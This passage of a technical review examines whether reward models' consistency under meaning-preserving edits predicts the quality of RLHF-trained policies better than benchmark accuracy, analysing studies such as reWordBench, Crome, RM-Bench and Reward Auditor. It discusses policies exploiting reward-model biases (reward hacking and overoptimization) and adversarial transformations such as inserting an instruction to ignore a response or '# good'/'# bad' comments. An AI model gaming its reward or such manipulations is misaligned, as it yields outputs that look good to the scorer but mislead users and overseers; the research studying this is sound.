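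On-policy accuracy can even signal harm. If the labels reflect the true value q − 2z, the biased reward model is about 74% accurate on the benchmark but 40% accurate on the policy's answers. On-policy accuracy falls below 50% exactly when cws² is greater than 1, which is also when selection and training start to lower the true value. This check works even if nobody thought of cheerfulness in advance, whereas a perturbation test finds only the biases that somebody decided to test for.

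The evidence that on-policy accuracy predicts better is mixed, however. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on responses from the same Llama model they later optimised. Its rank correlation with policy quality was 0.64 for best-of-n, against 0.75 for accuracy on the original RewardBench responses. For PPO it was 0.65, against 0.61. The example suggests this may be because their ten reward models differed mainly in random label noise, which should reduce accuracy by about the same amount on either set of responses. A feature whose spread differs between the benchmark and the policy would matter more, and may partly explain why mismatched reward models did badly under PPO in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

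On-policy accuracy is also less useful once training has changed the policy. With β = 0.25 and w = s = 1, average cheerfulness rises by 4 standard deviations. The starting policy writes an answer that cheerful about once in 30,000 tries, so labelled pairs from before training would contain almost none. If cheerfulness is harmless in ordinary amounts and only becomes a problem at 3 or 4 standard deviations, those pairs would not reveal the problem. A tester can edit an answer to be that cheerful and check whether the reward model still scores it higher, but people would have to judge whether such answers are worse.

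The appendix of the study by Wen and colleagues contains a hint of this. They repeated the PPO runs with different KL penalties, and the rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.48 without a penalty and 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, as we would expect if accuracy predicts better for policies that stay closer to the initial policy. But the Pearson correlations rose and fell irregularly, and the 0.48 is well below the 0.61 that the main experiment found without a penalty, so differences of this size could be noise.

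Predicting the result requires both the weight w and some measure of exposure, which is how often the policy produces the pattern and the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose one reward model has w = 1 for a feature with s = 0.1 in the policy's answers, and another has w = 0.3 for a feature with s = 1. The perturbation test finds a larger bias in the first model, but training moves that model's feature by 0.01/β and the second model's by 0.3/β, which is 30 times as far.

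### A constant reward is perfectly invariant

A reward model that gives every answer the same score passes every invariance test, but a policy can't learn from it because no answer scores above the average.

A less extreme version of this problem affects any test that reports raw score changes. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 0.1 also multiplies every perturbation effect by 0.1. The model then looks ten times as consistent, though its rankings and best-of-n choices don't change.

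The same thing can happen by accident when developers train a reward model to be less sensitive. If the reward is r = aq + wz, where a is the weight on quality, accuracy is now 1 − arctan(ws/a)/π, so for a given s it depends on the ratio of w to a. If training against perturbations halves w from 1 to 0.5 but also cuts a from 1 to 0.25, the raw perturbation effect halves, but accuracy at s = 1 falls from 75% to 65%. Dividing the effect by the standard deviation of the rewards shows that the model got worse, since the result rises from 0.71 to 0.89. This correction still doesn't measure whether the rewards are related to quality, because a reward of pure noise has plenty of spread and an average signed change of zero.

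### Reward variance and the speed of learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that nearly constant rewards are a problem too, even when they rank every answer correctly. The paper considers rewards between −1 and 1 and a language model that chooses each token through a softmax. Training follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps. Let V be the reward variance, meaning the variance of the reward over the starting policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Let t be the time until the average reward on a given prompt has risen by some fixed amount. Then

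t ≥ C / V^(1/3)

This holds whether t is the time needed to raise the training reward or the true reward. The constant C depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the policy's logits respond to changes in its weights. Dividing V by 1,000 multiplies the lower bound on t by ten. A constant reward has V = 0, so the policy never improves.

The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks along with the reward variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly after a few steps, but the paper also shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small, so training can't speed up much.

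The theorem implies that low variance makes training slow, but it doesn't imply that high variance makes it fast. It also doesn't give a useful estimate of how many steps a real run needs, because C contains the factor 1/(8L²), where L is the maximum length in tokens. For L = 1,000, this factor is about one ten-millionth.

Accuracy doesn't appear in the bound, and a further theorem shows that higher accuracy need not mean faster improvement for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every possible response. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which improvement takes arbitrarily long. It ranks all responses correctly but gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. There is also an almost completely inaccurate reward model with which improvement is fast, provided the KL penalty is not too large. It gives a high score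 to one good response and ranks nearly all other pairs the wrong way round. If there are 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. With this reward model, improvement takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that the starting policy gives to the good response.

Accuracy alone therefore can't guarantee fast learning, though these constructions are extreme and don't imply that accurate reward models generally train policies poorly. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

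Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises their variance by a factor of 100, but this is not an easy fix for low variance, because real training estimates gradients from samples and scaling the rewards also scales the noise in those estimates. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards did not change the trends. The theorem does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group.

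### Testing the theorem on language models

To test the theory, the researchers used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an older open language model. They treated scores from the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used ArmoRM to label both kinds. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, and also trained a policy directly on the ArmoRM scores. They normalised all rewards to the same scale.

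| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on on-policy pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. The correlation was −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

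The compressed model strongly affects these numbers. We can work out from the published rank correlations that the reward model with 50% on-policy pairs produced the best policy, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, then the compressed model, and finally the one with no on-policy pairs. Without the compressed model, the rank correlation with the result is 0.6 for both reward variance and on-policy accuracy, and −0.3 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. Reward variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five remaining reward models in exactly the same order, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them matters. Five reward models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the cheerfulness example, in which a reward model can be accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own. The researchers also report that reward models of this kind tended to cause reward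 hacking.

For the first couple of passes, the true reward rose faster under one of the imperfect reward models than under ArmoRM, but this lead did not last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

A second experiment paired four public reward models with several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed between policies, as another theorem in the paper had suggested it could. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score of the four, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not in the true reward.

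### Where the variance comes from

High reward variance can result from bias. In the cheerfulness example, the variance of the reward is 1 + w²s². On the policy's answers, an unbiased reward model has a variance of 1, and a biased one with w = 1 has a variance of 2. Judged by variance alone, the biased model would look like the better teacher.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that variance helps when it separates good answers from bad ones and hurts when it separates equally good ones. They assume that quality comes in a limited number of levels. They measure discriminative ability, the probability that the better of two answers gets the higher score, and specificity, the probability that two equally good answers get the same score, within some tolerance. A constant reward has perfect specificity but no discriminative ability.

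If accuracy counts ties, it is a weighted sum of discriminative ability and consistency. But most benchmarks contain only pairs with a clear winner, so they measure discriminative ability alone. Viswanathan and colleagues give an example of how much this can miss. Neighbouring quality levels are one point of reward apart, and each score contains an error spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5. A better answer always outscores a worse one, so accuracy on pairs with a winner is 100%. But the scores of equally good answers still differ by more than 0.1 points in 81% of pairs. If the error reflects something that is easier to learn than quality, as they assume, the policy can raise its reward by learning that instead.

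This may be the clearest case for testing consistency, because the reward model would be 100% accurate even on labelled pairs of the policy's own answers if those pairs left out ties. A meaning-preserving edit deliberately creates a tie, since the original and the edited answer should be equally good. Any difference in score is then an error, and testers can make the same kind of edit to many answers to see whether the reward model tends to favour one version.

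Viswanathan and colleagues also tried removing the unwanted variance. They ran each reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off to estimate how uncertain each score was, then gave the same whole-number reward to answers whose scores they could not clearly tell apart. In a simulated test, the reward mixed instruction following with an irrelevant preference about style. Policies trained on the raw reward overdid the style and followed instructions less well, while those trained on the grouped reward kept their ability to follow instructions. With popular reward models, grouping was never significantly worse than the raw scores on tests of instruction following and maths, and was often much better. These results support the idea that score differences between equally good answers harm training. However, grouping also replaces the gaps between better and worse answers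 with whole-number steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

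## Do more consistent reward models produce better policies in controlled comparisons?

The cheerfulness example shows how an inconsistent reward model could harm a policy despite scoring well on accuracy. To test whether this happens in practice, researchers can take two reward models that differ in consistency but are otherwise as similar as possible. They can then use each one to train the same starting policy, or to select among its responses, and compare the results. Off-the-shelf models are a poor choice because the more consistent one may also be larger. When Shen and colleagues attacked reward models of four sizes with small edits to the responses, the model with 7 billion parameters was the most robust and the one with 0.1 billion was the least.

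Studies usually train two versions of the same reward model, one with an added incentive to be consistent. The added incentive has generally led to better policies, but it has often changed more than the reward model's consistency.

### Matching answers to similar questions

Shen and colleagues ran the first such test in 2023, using their Contrast Instructions dataset. Each item has two similar questions with different answers, and the answer that people preferred for each. The items come from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. To find questions that looked alike but differed in meaning, the researchers compared the questions' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9.

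They defined two measures:

response consistency = share of items where r(A, answer A) > r(A, answer B)

instruction consistency = share of items where r(A, answer A) > r(B, answer A)

Reward models built from LLaMA 7B, an early open language model, averaged 53.6% for response consistency and 49.4% for instruction consistency. Random guessing gets 50% on both, and three of the researchers, voting by majority on 100 items, got about 82%. The same reward models got 75.6% on ordinary test pairs. The wrong answer in a contrast item is usually a good answer to the other question, so a reward model can't reject it just for being badly written.

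Both measures test sensitivity, but only response consistency should affect a policy much. Suppose we add to every score a number c(x) that depends only on the question. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers to each question or the theoretical optimum of RLHF, because the weight of every answer to that question is multiplied by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β). But it can completely change instruction consistency, which compares scores across questions.

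Shen and colleagues added contrast pairs to the training data to make the reward models more consistent. Response consistency rose from 53.6% to 64.2% (10.6 points, although their table lists 11.2), and instruction consistency rose from 49.4% to 62.9%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. They call the consistency gains unfair because the added pairs had the same format as the test.

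They then trained two LLaMA 7B policies with PPO on questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, one with the standard reward model and one with the contrast-trained one. On StackExchange data, contrast training had raised response consistency from 50.1% to 60.9% and accuracy from 67.3% to 67.9%. GPT-4 graded the policies' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of reasoning and instruction following, and human raters judged their answers to 500 StackExchange questions:

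| Measure | Standard reward model | Contrast-trained reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |

One question was whether "lemonade" is countable. The policy trained with the standard reward model answered that it is uncountable and can't be used for a single glass, but then recommended ordering "a lemonade". The other policy answered that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade. Shen and colleagues observed that the first policy's answers tended to become less useful as they went on.

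Relevance didn't improve, which is surprising because response consistency measures whether a reward model can recognise an answer to the wrong question. But the policy's answers were already about 92% relevant, so it rarely made the kind of mistake that contrast training helps a reward model catch. The gain in usefulness may mean that the reward model also got better at telling whether an on-topic answer resolves the question, which neither measure tests.

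The usefulness gain is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the test only accounts for variation between questions, not between training runs, and there was only one policy of each kind. If usefulness varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, two runs would differ by 6.9 points or more about 10% of the time.

It's also unclear which reward model trained the better policy. The main text describes the contrast-trained one, which was trained on more data, so the additional data could explain the better policy. An appendix describes one trained with ConvexDA, which replaces some training responses with versions containing synonyms. ConvexDA adds no examples, but it only raised response consistency on StackExchange from 50.1% to 53.1%, which is probably too small a change to explain the better policy.

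### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tested invariance instead. Their benchmark, reWordBench, applies 28 transformations to the labelled pairs in RewardBench. Some use fixed templates, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of a text, or putting the better response in the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Others imitate everyday noise with typos, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to code, maths or safety. One adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one.

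In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solutions always gave the final answer in a box, while the wrong solutions always gave it under a heading. A transformation that swapped the two formats exposed this flaw, reducing reward models' accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, and all of them lost accuracy when the test pairs were transformed, often falling below 50%. Among the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate model on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

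To train a more consistent reward model, they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response in HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings. They then minimised the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where s is the human rating, y′ is the paraphrase of y, and α = 10. (This is slightly simplified, since HelpSteer2 rates five aspects of each response.) Suppose that the rating is 4 and the reward model gives the response 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.0. The loss is 0.04 + 6.4 = 6.44. Giving both of them 3.4 reduces the loss to 0.36, even though the original's score is now further from its rating. The penalty can therefore make a reward model more consistent at the expense of accuracy.

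As a control, they trained another reward model on the same responses and paraphrases without the penalty. It treated each paraphrase as one more example with the same rating:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

If a and b are the two errors, this equals (a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2. The control therefore also penalises the difference between the scores, but with a weight of 1/2 instead of 10. Comparing these two reward models shows the effect of a stronger consistency penalty when the text is the same.

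The accuracies below are averages over the transformations that apply to each subset of RewardBench:

| Subset | Pairs | Standard | Control | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Original | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Chat | Transformed | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | Original | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| Chat Hard | Transformed | 54.1% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Safety | Original | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
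| Safety | Transformed | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | Original | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Reasoning | Transformed | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

With the penalty, accuracy on the original pairs fell in all four subsets. The drop in accuracy when the pairs were transformed roughly halved, from 15.3 to 7.9 points for Chat and from 16.6 to 8.7 for Chat Hard. But more than half of the reduction for Chat Hard, and all of the reduction for Safety, came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. For Safety, accuracy on the transformed pairs also fell.

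The penalty didn't always help with paraphrases, the only transformation used in training. On Chat Hard, the drop under paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and on Reasoning it rose from 4.9 to 5.5. The drop under the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points on Chat Hard and from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that the training generalises. It also suggests that the penalty did more than make scores stable under rewording. It may, for example, have reduced the reward model's reliance on surface features in general.

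### What the paraphrase penalty did for the policy

To measure the effect on outputs, Wu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and had each reward model pick the best. They also fine-tuned that policy on the best-of-64 choices, a method called RAFT, and sampled from the result once per prompt. Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared the outputs. Those chosen or trained with the penalised reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with those from the standard one. (Policies aligned with the reward models beat the starting policy in 60% to 80% of comparisons.)

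This is the best evidence among these experiments that consistency can matter more than accuracy. The penalised reward model was less accurate on every subset of RewardBench, yet it led to better outputs. Best-of-64 depends only on how the outputs are ranked, so a change in the scale of the rewards can't explain the gain. But the result compares only two reward models, and even a useless measurement that differs between them has an even chance of ranking the better one higher.

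The penalised reward model was also trained on paraphrases that the standard one was not. Comparing outputs with the control could have shown whether this mattered, but Wu and colleagues report comparisons only with outputs from the standard reward model's policy and the starting policy. The control was more consistent than the standard reward model on reWordBench, so the paraphrases alone may account for some of the improvement in outputs.

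The choice of judge is another possible explanation. Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the paraphrases and judged the outputs, and the policy was also a Llama 3 model. Training on the paraphrases may have made the reward model better at scoring text in the Llama 3 style, or brought its preferences closer to the judge's. Human raters or a judge from another model family would have avoided this problem.

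Wu and colleagues checked whether the judge just preferred longer answers. When they compared outputs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, the penalised reward model won 58% of comparisons for best-of-64 on RewardBench prompts, 57% for best-of-64 on UltraFeedback prompts, and 52% for RAFT. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is between 6 and 10 points. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain for best-of-64, but the RAFT result is consistent with no gain.

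Wu and colleagues didn't run PPO or any other online reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 keeps the policy close to where it started, and RAFT learns from a fixed set of those choices, so neither lets the policy repeatedly search for responses that the reward model overrates. The size of the rewards would also matter in PPO. A strong penalty on score differences encourages smaller scores overall and, at the extreme, a constant reward, which is useless. With a fixed KL penalty, smaller scores mean weaker optimization. These differences make it hard to assume that other alignment methods would give similar results, as Wu and colleagues expect.

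### Training for sensitivity and invariance together

Srivastava and colleagues trained a reward model for both halves of consistency with a method called Crome. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash listed the qualities that matter in an answer, then rewrote an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. In an example from the 2026 version of their paper, the question asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and the rewrites make a weak answer more accurate or more concise. They then trained the reward model on these pairs with the usual loss, so that it scores the better version higher.

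For invariance, they attach two answers to an unrelated question. For instance, they pair two answers about the themes of an English Renaissance comedy with a question about standards for serial data connections. Neither answer helps, so the reward model should score them equally. The loss for such a tie is

−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

where Δ is the difference in reward. It is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ = 0, and reaches 1.13 when Δ = 2. The two answers may differ in length, tone or format, so this loss discourages the reward model from rewarding any of these, and nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance.

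They trained three kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback: a standard one, Crome, and RRM, an earlier method that also mismatches questions and answers. The table shows the results for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT that read both responses together before choosing one. reWordBench was not public at the time, so they reproduced it from its paper and from correspondence with Wu and colleagues.

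| Accuracy on | Standard | RRM | Crome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback validation pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Reward models that score each response separately showed the same pattern. Accuracy on new pairs from the training distribution did not indicate that Crome was better, but RewardBench, an ordinary accuracy benchmark, did. In this experiment, a developer using only RewardBench would have picked the same reward model as one using reWordBench.

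Accuracy on reWordBench depends on more than consistency, since a reward model that starts out more accurate can lose more accuracy and still score higher. According to the averages in the table, accuracy fell from RewardBench to reWordBench by 26% of its original value for the standard reward model, 22% for RRM and 17% for Crome, though the paper's text gives about 20% for Crome. At least half of Crome's eight-point lead over RRM on reWordBench therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the original pairs.

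For best-of-n, each reward model chose among responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT to the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 judged the choices. The last column leaves out ties:

| n | Crome wins | Standard wins | Ties | Crome's share without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

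With this many prompts, a two-thirds share is far larger than sampling error could produce. Crome's share excluding ties hardly changes with n. It wins more often at n = 32 because there are fewer ties, probably because two reward models are less likely to pick the same response out of 32 than out of 4. Srivastava and colleagues argue instead that Crome handles rare spurious features better, which tend to appear when n is large, but we would then expect its share excluding ties to rise with n.

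Crome also beat RRM by almost exactly the same margin, winning 45.5% to 22.0% at n = 32. If consistency drove the result, RRM should have been harder to beat, because it was 4.7 points more accurate than the standard reward model on reWordBench. This evidence is indirect, since the published win rates don't include a comparison between RRM and the standard reward model. But it suggests that a moderate gain on reWordBench can have little effect on which responses a reward model selects.

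The researchers also measured safety on WildGuardTest, which contains harmful and harmless prompts. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts for which an attack gets through:

| n | Attack success, standard | Attack success, Crome | Refusals of harmless prompts, standard | Refusals of harmless prompts, Crome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.2% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 36.4% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
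| 32 | 42.1% | 39.4% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

Crome's advantage over the standard reward model on attacks grows from 0.6 points at n = 2 to 2.7 points at n = 32, though Crome also leads to slightly more refusals of harmless prompts. But selecting from more answers made the outputs less safe with both reward models. From n = 2 to n = 32, the attack success rate rose by 9.3 points with the standard reward model and by 7.2 with Crome, so Crome removed less than a quarter of the increase. Both reward models seem to give higher scores to answers that comply with the request, including harmful ones.

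Part of Crome's gain probably comes from Gemini's knowledge. The rewrites contain Gemini's judgments about what would make an answer better, which the standard reward model isn't trained on. When the researchers used a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, to write the examples, Crome's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 67.9% on reWordBench and from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench. It still beat both baselines, so the method doesn't depend entirely on a strong teacher. Crome also keeps only the added examples that a standard reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and training on difficult examples can help for reasons unrelated to consistency.

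The researchers also tried other ways to train for invariance, using the same sensitivity examples in every version. The version with mismatched questions did best on RewardBench. Another version, which rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content and labelled the two a tie, did best on reWordBench. Running best-of-n with both would show whether the more accurate or the more consistent model selects better answers, but the published win rates don't include this comparison.

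In the 2026 version, Srivastava and colleagues also trained policies with DPO and report substantially higher win rates with Crome than with the baselines. This extends the finding from best-of-n selection to training, though not to online training. But Crome was also more accurate on RewardBench, so the DPO results, like the best-of-n results, can't separate the effect of consistency from that of accuracy.

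### Changing the reward without adding text

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the same pairs and changed only the training objective, so extra data can't explain a gain. They found that Bradley-Terry training makes the internal states from which a reward model computes its scores vary too much in size, which can produce extreme rewards. To discourage extreme rewards in either direction, they added a term that pushes the sum of the rewards in each training batch toward zero.

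They also trained policies with online reinforcement learning, using RLOO, a relative of PPO, and reward models with 8 billion parameters. With the new reward model, the policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares chat responses, were 40% shorter and the win rate was 7% higher. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain the higher win rate. The ordinary reward model may well have encouraged padding. In a separate experiment, policies trained with the regularised reward models also agreed more closely with a gold preference model.

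Hong and colleagues, however, measure robustness as accuracy, not as stability under paraphrasing. They test four kinds of pairs, according to whether the prompts are new to the reward model and whether the responses come from language models represented in its training data. This test is related to consistency, because a reward model that relies on the quirks of particular language models should do badly on it. The new objective also improved accuracy by more than 5% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of harder preference judgments. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the importance of accuracy on unfamiliar responses than for the importance of consistency.

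The grouped rewards of Viswanathan and colleagues come closer to isolating consistency, since grouping leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. But grouping also changes the gaps between better and worse answers.

The experiment by Hong and colleagues has a similar problem. Limiting extreme rewards can weaken optimization, much as a larger KL penalty would. Weaker optimization could by itself shorten the answers, and it could also raise the win rate if the ordinary policy had already been trained past its peak. Comparing the new policy with earlier checkpoints of the ordinary one at the same KL distance from the starting policy could rule this out. If the new policy's answers were still shorter and better, the improvement would have to come from what the reward model rewards rather than from weaker optimization.

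## Across many reward models, do perturbation scores predict policy quality better than accuracy?

Estimating how well a consistency score predicts policy quality takes many reward models. Comparing two can show which one trains the better policy, but not how well the score would predict the result for a third. Tiwari and colleagues combined perturbation tests with reinforcement learning, but they used only three reward models, which is too few for a correlation. A few other studies report correlations, but the strongest ones are harder to interpret than they seem.

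### Accuracy when style favours the wrong answer

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at such a benchmark. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a right answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the answers, so a reward model can't pick out the wrong one by recognizing a weaker language model's style. In one pair, the only difference is that the wrong answer says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition.

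GPT-4o also wrote each answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison normal if both answers have the same style, easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard if the wrong answer does. A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on all three kinds of comparison.

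| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 reward models tested, but it scored below chance on the hard comparisons. SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy among the top 20, but its easy accuracy was 12 points lower. It seems to have the opposite bias, toward short, plain answers, which raises hard accuracy. The gap between easy and hard accuracy would be a better measure of consistency.

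Liu and colleagues tested the benchmark's predictive value on four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series and the four policies trained with them. The reward models differed only in their preference data, and all four PPO runs used the same settings. To measure a policy's style bias, they compared its score on a chat benchmark before and after an adjustment for length and Markdown. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat tended to produce policies whose scores fell less after the adjustment. We would expect this if policies inherit style preferences. However, with only four reward models, even a perfect ordering would happen by chance one time in 24.

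Liu and colleagues also found a Pearson correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between the benchmark and the policies' results in maths, code and safety, compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. These p-values imply 12 data points, which must be four reward models times three areas. Even if the points were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.03 to 0.85 for the benchmark and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The points are not independent, because each reward model supplies three of them.

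Liu and colleagues used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, arguing that code answers nearly always use the same style. That is reasonable, but someone who had seen the results could have argued equally well for another combination. They don't report the correlation for normal accuracy in all three areas, so we can't tell whether RM-Bench did better than RewardBench because it varies the style or because its errors are subtler.

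### Removing the shortcut from maths problems

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) made a similar change to maths problems. In RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. Human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, according to *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training maths models, so a reward model can tell correct solutions from wrong ones without checking any maths. In the new benchmark, RewardMATH, GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution, which is then compared with nine wrong solutions from language models. Accuracy on the RewardBench problems had passed 95%, but most reward models scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH.

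Part of this drop comes from comparing the correct solution with nine wrong ones instead of one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with one wrong solution and 10% of the time with nine. If a reward model had an independent 87.5% chance of beating each wrong solution, it would beat all nine only 30% of the time.

The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlate only weakly. The experiments included best-of-n and PPO, with a synthetic gold reward. Like RewardBench 2, RewardMATH has a format that resembles best-of-n, so its stronger correlation isn't surprising.

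RewardMATH and RM-Bench both report how often the reward model picks the right answer, so neither is a pure test of consistency. But they suggest that accuracy predicts policy quality poorly partly because of the test pairs used to measure it.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, 2025), a later paper by the same lead author, examines how well benchmarks predict overoptimization. Benchmarks that correlated extremely highly with overoptimization correlated less well with some downstream results, so the paper recommends using overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal. A nearly constant reward, for example, would cause little overoptimization but wouldn't improve the policy either.

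### Measuring the drop in confidence

The most direct evidence for perturbation scores comes from Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*. For each labelled pair, they compute the reward model's confidence, M, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred response beats the rejected one. They then perturb the pair and compute the confidence again, M′. With D = M − M′ as the drop for one pair, the effect size over all pairs is

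e = mean(D) / standard deviation(D)

A perturbation that reduces the margin between the responses from 3 points to 1 lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.73 without affecting accuracy.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to regular drops than to large ones. A drop of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04 has an effect size of 0.5, while a drop of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.40 has an effect size of 0.25. When the margins are small, the division also makes e nearly independent of the scale of the scores.

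The measure can miss two problems. Zang and colleagues define the perturbation as a change to the whole pair, so a constant bonus for length cancels out, like the bonus for bullets in the earlier example. The effect size measures how much worse the reward model distinguishes good responses from bad ones after the change, not how much a policy could gain by writing longer answers. A reward model that scores at random would also pass, because it can't distinguish good responses from bad ones even before the change, so its average drop in confidence would be about zero.

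To check whether a drop could be chance, they use a permutation test. If the perturbation has no systematic effect, each D is as likely to be positive as negative. They therefore flip the signs at random many times and recompute the test statistic, which is e·√N for N pairs. If c of B random versions give a value at least as large as the real one, then

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

For example, with B = 999 and c = 9, p is 0.01. The test doesn't assume that the drops are normally distributed, and often they weren't. Because testing ten perturbations gives ten chances of a false positive, the researchers also adjust the significance thresholds to limit the share of significant results that are false positives.

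Five of the ten perturbations change the prompt:

- adding quotation marks or other emphasis
- putting extra spaces around punctuation
- appending a random username
- appending a random web link
- introducing typing errors

The other five change the responses:

- replacing words with synonyms
- expanding the text
- rewriting it in Markdown
- translating it
- translating it while also expanding and formatting it

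Expanding an answer may add content as well as words, so not all of these edits strictly preserve meaning.

Zang and colleagues applied the ten perturbations to 26 reward models, using pairs from RM-Bench. On the chat pairs, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 reward models, and synonyms did the same for 20. Changes to the prompt had less effect, and most reward models were robust on maths and code. Only four reward models had no significant drop on chat under any perturbation. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RM-Bench in 2024, had significant drops under eight of the ten perturbations, more than any other reward model.

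SOLAR's apparent consistency depended heavily on the choice of test. It had the highest hard accuracy in RM-Bench's top 20, but in this audit it had the largest drops of all 26 reward models when responses were longer (0.77) or in Markdown (0.91).

### What the correlation of −0.88 measures

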